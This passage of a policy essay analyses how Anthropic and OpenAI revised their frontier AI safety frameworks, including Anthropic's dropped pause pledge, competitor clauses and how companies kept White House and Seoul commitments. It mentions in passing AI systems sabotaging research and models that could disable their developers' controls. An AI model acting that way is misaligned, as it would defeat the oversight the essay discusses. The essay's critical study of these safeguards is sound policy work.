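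In May 2025, Anthropic changed one footnote in its framework and called the revision minor. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The revision also excluded any insider who had persistent access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. For automated research, it considered sabotage by the AI system itself the main danger.

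### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models from low to critical risk in four areas. The 2025 version has two levels, High for capabilities that make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous and Critical for those that open unprecedented routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table compares the two versions. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

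| | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction, and OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if risk after safeguards scores "medium" or below | High models allowed once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Looser on paper; OpenAI called its old way of scoring safeguards flawed |
| Persuasion | One of the four areas | Outside the framework | Looser; does not meet the new criteria for severe harm |
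| Nuclear and radiological threats | Part of a tracked area | Research only | Looser; full study needs classified information |
| Self-replication | Could make a model critical | Research only | Looser; the threat is not well enough understood |
| When to test | Among other times, whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before releases that might cross a threshold; earlier if forecasts justify it | Looser; no direct reason |
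| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and testers are available | Looser; no direct reason |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | Lower priority | Looser; continuous attack testing instead |
| Critical cyber ability | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter, because a model reaches it sooner; no direct reason |
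| Models that act against their makers' wishes | Evidence of alignment at the critical level | Safeguards also before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber ability | Tighter; such models could disable OpenAI's own controls |

The looser release rule may have reduced safety less than its wording implies. OpenAI used to measure safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, but a determined attacker may still get past the safeguards of a model that refuses test questions. The 2025 version requires a report on each safeguard and how well it works. However, the new rule is harder for outsiders to check, because they could have compared a published score with the old limit of "medium" but cannot tell when a company has "sufficiently" minimised a risk.

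OpenAI did not explain in its change log why it changed the testing rule. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it observed that models now improve more often, and sometimes without a major training run. That is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, though OpenAI could have kept the old trigger and added new ones.

Reactions to OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework were partly critical. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the new version was not "much of a commitment" and expressed moderate worry about its thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

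### Competitor clauses

Both companies' 2025 frameworks contain a competitor clause. Anthropic's, a footnote to the amendment procedure, applies when a rival has crossed or is about to cross a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

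OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and attached more conditions. The company must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this provision.

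The main differences are that Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival and did not have to stay above the rival's standard. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it assesses safeguards, and it can do so without meeting any of the clause's conditions, such as making a public announcement.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If Birch's public model already helps anyone who asks to make a virus, Alder protects few people by withholding a similar one, and it loses customers. A clause could even deter Birch, which no longer benefits from going fast in their prisoner's dilemma if it knows Alder will quickly match it. Making each player's choice depend on the other's is one of the solutions Schelling described. The 2025 clauses, however, only let the two companies lower their safeguards, and neither promised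 to raise them if a rival did.

### How a test of added risk can let risk rise

The competitor clauses rely on a test of marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the danger that already exists. The result depends on what the developer compares the model with.

Suppose other companies' models already create a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, and every developer accepts a release if it raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. The next release could bring the risk to 1.1%, and the one after that to 1.21%. If four developers each release two models a year that raise the risk by the full tenth, the risk is about 2.1% after one year and 4.6% after two, even though every developer has followed the rule. If they instead measured the total increase against the original 1%, the first of these releases would reach the limit and the second would exceed it.

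For their weapons thresholds, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses 2023. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it is "net new" compared with older tools. This is one of five criteria that OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly inspired. Because the 2021 and 2023 baselines are fixed, a rival's latest release does not make a new model look harmless. The competitor clauses instead compare a model with whatever rivals have done most recently, and neither clause sets a numerical limit on added risk.

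Safeguards can also weaken step by step. Suppose Alder's filters catch 95% of dangerous requests and Birch's catch only 60%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Alder and a third developer could both go down to 61%. The least careful company would then set the standard for everyone, but no one could use the clause to go below it. A clause without that floor would let Alder go down to 50%, and Birch, if it had the same clause, could then cite Alder's weaker filters to go lower still. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent some of this, but each company would apply the condition only to its own change.

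How much risk one more careless developer adds depends on the type of danger. A second chatbot that explains how to make a virus may add little to the risk from the first, but each poorly guarded set of model weights gives thieves another target.

### Learning or retreat

Developers had good reasons to revise their early frameworks. In 2023, OpenAI described its risk levels as "speculative". Anthropic's threshold for self-copying was a stopgap, and a rule that leads to hurried tests should be changed. Anthropic (2026) wrote that after more than two years it had learned a great deal about its policy's benefits and shortcomings. If companies could never amend their first guesses, they would have spent effort on the wrong dangers or hesitated to promise anything specific.

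Critics can reply that the companies often relaxed rules just as those rules became inconvenient. Anthropic's review of its policy's first year found that the company had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The revision that followed doubled the interval between tests and removed the buffer. Anthropic said the lapses had posed minimal risk and showed that the policy needed more flexibility.

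One way to tell whether a change to a safety framework reflects learning or a retreat from earlier commitments is to ask whether the developer's reason would justify the same change at a company with no competitors and no launch date. A finding about the danger or about how well a test works would justify it, unlike the burden of compliance or a rival's conduct. It also matters whether outsiders can check the finding, and whether the new rule is at least as cautious as the old one where the evidence is uncertain.

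By this test, the change to self-copying looks like learning, though Anthropic's changelog gives its conclusion without the evidence. The exclusion of insiders also rests on an argument about the danger. But when Anthropic made that change, all its models were still under the weaker ASL-2 standard, so it relaxed the ASL-3 rule before any of them had to meet it. Removing the buffer does worse on the test, because being unable to measure how close a model is to a dangerous level is a reason to widen the margin, not remove it. OpenAI did not base its removal of persuasion on a finding that the danger had shrunk. In 2023 it had warned that a highly persuasive model could dramatically affect elections, and in 2025 it decided that such harms were outside the framework's purpose. The competitor clauses fail the test by definition, because the reason for them is what rivals do.

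Some of the additions, such as OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models, address dangers that the first versions barely covered. But both companies also weakened several commitments that an outsider could have checked, such as a testing interval, a compute trigger or a maximum risk score, or replaced them with their own judgement. Losing checkable commitments matters more to a rival than the number of thresholds does, because Birch can rely on a commitment only if it can see whether Alder is keeping it.

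Anthropic has since replaced the 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since 8 July, was current in mid-November 2026 and still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the old thresholds still applied at that point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

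## Which public promises were kept and missed from 2023 to 2025

A company can weaken a promise by rewriting it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their frameworks, or fail to keep it as written. Outsiders have tried to measure how well companies kept two sets of commitments, those made to the White House starting in 2023 and those made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### What the companies promised the White House

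The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on that September, and Apple did in July 2024.

The promises had no common deadline. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), pointed out that the promises did not say who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Most did not require a company to show the public what it had done. The main exception was a promise to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering its safety tests and limitations. For the first seven signatories, a model was within scope only if it was more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier".

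The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Scores for the sixteen signatories

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They gave a company a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest and blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

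Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied widely across the eight promises.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
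| Share information about dangers with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have testers attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no models that produce audio or images and most of that half received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any promise.

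Protecting model weights is the lowest-scoring area, at 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The figures differ because the paper gives Palantir zero for weight security in one part and full marks in another.

Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the promises better. Six of the first seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety association, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. So signing early may matter less than being a large frontier developer with staff to do and publish this kind of work. Some promises also made little sense for the later signatories, several of which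 hardly train their own models.

Stricter grading could have given the same companies lower scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who examined the commitments a year after the first companies signed them, told Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the companies had technically met most of them, but often weakly. Microsoft's rewards for reporting flaws, for example, did not cover jailbreaks, yet Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for that promise. Stein-Perlman also found that Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which it said could be a precursor to self-copying.

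### What the companies had to publish after Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

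Under the Seoul commitments, each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. This is a pledge to pause, but each company judges for itself whether the risk is too high. The signatories could also change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the changes publicly. So Anthropic and OpenAI did not break the commitments merely by revising their approaches in 2025.

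MLex (2025) reports that four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. The table shows where all twenty stood soon after the deadline. It draws on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and on the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| | Sixteen original signatories | Four that joined in February 2025 |
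|---|---|---|
| Framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Some other document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework of some kind, if xAI's draft counts. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that also checked the contents, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and failed six companies. It also found all the risk thresholds vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

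The deadline seems to have helped. METR's first comparison, in 2024, covered the policies of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with policies. Some of the nine new companies might have written a framework anyway, but the commitments gave them a common date and a rough list of contents. In December 2025 METR still counted the same twelve, and the other eight signatories were ten months late.

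### Grades in 2026

Two of the missing signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

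These grades reflect the experts' own view of what safety practices are adequate, not whether companies kept their promises. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk. The grades still allow a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that didn't. Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Alibaba, which didn't, scored 0.87. Mistral signed and scored lower than DeepSeek, which did not sign. The comparison isn't clean, because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have made similar promises at home, but signing at Seoul is weak evidence that a company is careful if it never wrote the framework it promised.

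### Individual cases

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided that access.

OpenAI's promise of computing power was probably the most expensive of the period. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and pledged it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge set no interim deadlines before 2027. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving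 the 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. He gave no figure for the computing power, so outsiders could not tell how much of the pledge OpenAI had met through other safety work.

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft, in which it promised a revised version within three months. That made the new version due in May 2025, but xAI let the date pass without a public explanation. Its finished framework is dated 20 August 2025. Writing it took little computing power and would hardly have delayed a model, so commercial pressure is a weak explanation for the delay. The experts who graded xAI for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 had a more serious complaint about the company, which was that no procedure connected its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

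Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and advertised it as its most intelligent model, so the White House promise to publish a report clearly applied. The model card, a short document describing a model and its tests, followed about three weeks later. Google told journalists that the release was experimental and that the card would come when the model became generally available. The White House commitments set no time limit, so Google could argue that it had complied. But the delay mattered to anyone judging the risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, the card disclosed that the model, which people had already been using for weeks, had passed Google's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

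OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, its name for the same sort of report, and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Whether that broke the promise depends on what "current" means in the commitments' scope. If it refers to July 2023, GPT-4.1 was in scope, because it was more capable than the GPT-4 of that year. If the frontier moves with each new release, OpenAI was right, because stronger models were already on sale. Under the second reading, a company could release any number of models just behind the leader without reporting on them. OpenAI had also been slow to publish a system card for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The card came out in February 2025, about three weeks after the product launched.

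### Did companies keep the cheap promises?

The promise to report on new models gives the clearest evidence that commercial incentives affected which commitments companies kept. All sixteen companies published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations. The effort of writing does not explain the gap, since both can go in the same document. A description of a model's abilities also advertises it, while a safety evaluation takes work that does little for sales and may embarrass the company.

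Cost explains only some of the record. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, though doing so is cheap and good publicity. Rewards for people who report flaws also cost little compared with training a model, yet the average score for them was 34%. Safety research can be expensive, but twelve of the sixteen companies earned that point, perhaps because the researchers gave credit for modest steps. Vagueness probably explains some of the record too. Companies can easily neglect a promise to help citizens understand AI when nobody knows what would count as keeping it. With the Seoul promise, the public at least knew what to look for and when.

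The low score for protecting model weights is the hardest to interpret. Developers have a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing their models, so many would keep this expensive promise without being asked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep promises without publishing any evidence, and that publishing everything about security could weaken it. Their method fails a well-guarded company that publishes nothing. It can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

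A promise kept in secret also gives a rival no reason to slow down. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, in a standard form, what they have done to meet each commitment.

Even a publicly visible missed promise is weak evidence for a race to the bottom. The six companies closest to the frontier, where competition should be fiercest, had the best scores on the White House commitments. On a simple version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, they should not have scored best, though large developers may just publish more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) described a widening gap between a few motivated companies that adopted stronger controls and others that neglected basic ones. The institute took this gap as proof that voluntary pledges are inadequate. It is good evidence that the pledges do not produce a common standard, but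 the gap should have narrowed if every company were matching the least careful one.

A company can also miss a promise because it doesn't believe in the danger. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral might have skipped its framework even without competitors.

Rushed testing is easier to link to competition than a missing document is. The Washington Post reported, according to Transformer, that OpenAI squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners. It did test the model before release, so its promise to do so would count as kept on a checklist like the one Wang and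 colleagues used.

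## Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in 2026

Anthropic openly withdrew one of its main promises when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In the first version, from 2023, the company had committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, as thezvi recalls in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 contains no such commitment.

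### What Anthropic still promises

For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now publishes what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it recommends that every frontier developer do. The plan and the recommendation nearly match for models that could help a novice make a known type of biological weapon. Anthropic already protects against this danger with safeguards it calls ASL-3, and it promises to keep them.

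For more dangerous models, Anthropic promises less than it recommends. If a model could help expert teams create new weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal it. That would probably take security near level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes as protection against theft by states. For itself, Anthropic promises only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the threat. Version 2.2 of its policy required at least security against theft by states for any Anthropic model that could dramatically speed up AI research.

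Anthropic also introduced two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for the company that are "not hard commitments". For example, Anthropic aims to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic will grade its own progress, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it could not reach it.

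Anthropic must produce a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. The company must admit in the report when a model poses a significant danger, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under version 2.2, the chief executive only had to inform them.

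### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on what its competitors do. The last row of the table describes a fourth, which the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes that its lead is significant |
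| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A careless competitor is close behind | Nothing specific | No |

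A "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. So a model that could help design a new pathogen but was mediocre at AI research would not trigger either promise to delay.

The promise that applies when Anthropic leads ends once that lead is no longer significant. Suppose Alder is ten months ahead of Birch and needs a year to show that its model is safe. If Alder considers any lead under two months insignificant, it waits eight months and then goes ahead without having shown that the model is safe. The delay gives a developer time for safety work, but less time when its rivals are closer. Anthropic does not say how many months "soon" covers. If it means half a year, and Mozilla is right that open-weight models trail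 the best American ones by about four months, it is doubtful that any developer could ever be in the lead.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the good outcome of a stag hunt, in which each side is careful because the others are. But a single careless rival releases Anthropic from the promise. The promise also depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to tell whether a scenario applies.

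As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic has reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. In 2023 it allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the way to causing an imminent global catastrophe, and the second version of the policy widened the exception. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals are careful or far behind. If developers knew how careful their rivals were, the two approaches might often lead to the same result. When they can't tell, the new policy does not require the strong safeguards that the old one kept in place.

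### A reason based on a forecast

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if one stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has "not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

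Anthropic therefore acted on a forecast about its rivals and did not claim that a rival's carelessness had already harmed it. Expectations alone can start a race to the bottom, so this does not refute the third link in the argument for binding rules. It does make the case weaker evidence for that link than it first appears, because nobody observed what Anthropic would have lost by keeping the pledge.

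Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that differs from the official one. He does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he strongly believes that today's conditions do not fit a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity. That by itself would fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer gains when its rival slows down alone. His objection makes more sense if those companies would keep racing even when offered a deal in which every developer paused, because then only an outside authority could hold them back.

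### Explanations other than competition

Anthropic also had reasons besides competition for dropping the pledge. Karnofsky describes the rewrite as primarily a correction of design flaws, and says he began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect.

Anthropic expected to need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. When it announced the change, it noted that RAND considers its highest security level, 5, "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will take help from the national security community. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting them so severely that the effect would be similar. The pledge was therefore likely to require a pause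 soon. Competition helps explain why Anthropic would not accept one that could last years, since a company without rivals would have faced the same technical obstacle but could have waited.

Tests were also less conclusive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that they are safe, but passing does not show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies end. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

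A company that pauses at such a threshold cannot persuade anyone else to stop, which weakens the hope that a pause would bring governments and rivals along. This is less clearly a reason to give up pausing, because uncertainty can also justify more caution.

Karnofsky's most important complaint about the old policy is that it put pressure on Anthropic's assessments of its own models. If the company had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its rules would have required a pause or slowdown that could have been extremely damaging. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. A law that orders a pause at a threshold but lets the developer judge whether its model has reached it creates the same pressure.

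Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, but policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky was disappointed by this shift, but he does not think it prompted Anthropic to drop the pledge, because he no longer considered it new by 2026. The political explanation is compatible with the one from competition, because Anthropic would not have had to choose between its pledge and its competitive position if governments had imposed the same safeguards on every developer.

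Commercial growth is harder to assess, because neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gives it as a reason. Karnofsky does say he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Anthropic has committed to spend so much on computing that a pause of several years could ruin it even if every rival stopped too. If commercial growth were the main reason, Anthropic would not want a joint pause either. Amodei said in January 2026 that he would prefer one, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because there is no risk in supporting a pause that nobody expects.

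Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had put in place on its own at what it calls reasonable cost, and gave up requirements that might have stopped its work. It would have done the same whether its main concern was competition, technical impossibility or revenue, so the choice does not show which of these led it to drop the pledge.

### The defence of the change

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the rewrite but later came to favour it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have admitted that it would not pause alone and offered more transparency in exchange.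 They prefer the third option because they think a company that is honest about its limits does less harm than one with commitments it will not follow. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

Karnofsky goes further and calls the new policy better for safety. He thinks a public target works when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better by trying for a personal record than for a world record. The old policy pushed Anthropic to make its models much more resistant to jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons, which he believes it would not otherwise have managed. That took work across many departments, and the published goal gave people in each of them a reason to cooperate. The goals for the next safety level did not have this effect because they were so remote that staff could only try approaches unlikely to succeed, or improve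 security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would alert people to the danger. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. A company that is ahead is in a better position to propose ending the race without a winner. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone could define those circumstances well enough in advance to promise a pause.

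Critics asked why Anthropic did not keep the pledge until it had to invoke the exception. Karnofsky answered that staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from. He also worried that a last-minute change would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

### The criticism

The main objection to dropping the pledge is that people had relied on it because they thought it was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Another critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant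 only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. thezvi, who collected these exchanges, argues that if senior employees like Hubinger were mistaken about the policy, Anthropic benefited enormously from the mistake, and outsiders could not reasonably consider this an accident. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its pledge was binding.

For thezvi, this was also the second such disappointment. Many people had understood that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and then it did. He concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and that outsiders must decide whether to trust the company's leaders. Some observers stopped giving weight to any developer's safety promises.

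One can make this criticism and still think the old pledge was unwise. Habryka thinks that it was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still answer for it. Otherwise, governments and rivals have less reason to trust the next promise. A public retreat by the developer with the strongest reputation for caution also lowers the confidence that developers need in one another to cooperate in a stag hunt.

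Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some may now drop their own pledges to pause without adding reports or roadmaps. They also think Anthropic's pledge had some force even with its exception, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They expect less reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits an unacceptable danger and justifies the release anyway. Anthropic could have made some easy promises without waiting for its rivals, they argue, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

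How much the change reduced safety depends partly on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's probability was near zero. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

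A pledge can still influence a company that would never carry out its threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic's public goals changed what its staff worked on. Karnofsky attributes most of this to the embarrassment of missing a goal that the leaders had endorsed, and concedes that it is an open question whether the Roadmap will work as well without the threat of a pause. thezvi, by contrast, concludes from the same history that the commitments helped because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. The record so far fits the fourth link in the argument for binding rules, with a qualification. The revisable promise produced costly safety work while the company could afford it, and the company withdrew the promise before the cost became prohibitive.

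### What Anthropic recommends instead

In the policy itself, Anthropic says that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which companies must analyse their risks and whether their arguments for safety are adequate. If countries do this through national regulation, they should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. In the meantime, auditors and standards bodies could do some of the work on a voluntary basis.

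Common rules could also make caution less burdensome. Anthropic says that developers under a credible regime would not have to treat each other as potential thieves of model weights, so each could plan its security around attackers outside it.

Karnofsky compares the system he would recommend to American drug regulation, in which the company makes the case for its product, and he agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies". Williams and Freund reply that if the problem is really one of collective action, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation. Amodei's essays in autumn 2026 partly address this criticism by calling for a federal law.

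### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It left the three scenarios unchanged, but in version 3.1, of 2 April, it added that they do not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances. The company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That covers the case of a careless rival close behind, but commits Anthropic only to considering a pause.

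Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and requiring Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Version 3.4, of 8 July, requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. It also narrowed access to the unredacted report inside the company. All staff with regular clearance were previously entitled to see it, but now Anthropic must show it to at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted copy.

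Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to reach it by significantly helping a capable team. Now it must be able to replace the scarce expertise of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so even great help to such a team would not be enough on its own. But the threshold became stricter in another way, because it now covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, while the old one required far more damage.

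The changes to the threshold for automated AI research matter most for the pledge, because that threshold defines a "highly capable" model and so determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July a model could meet it in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
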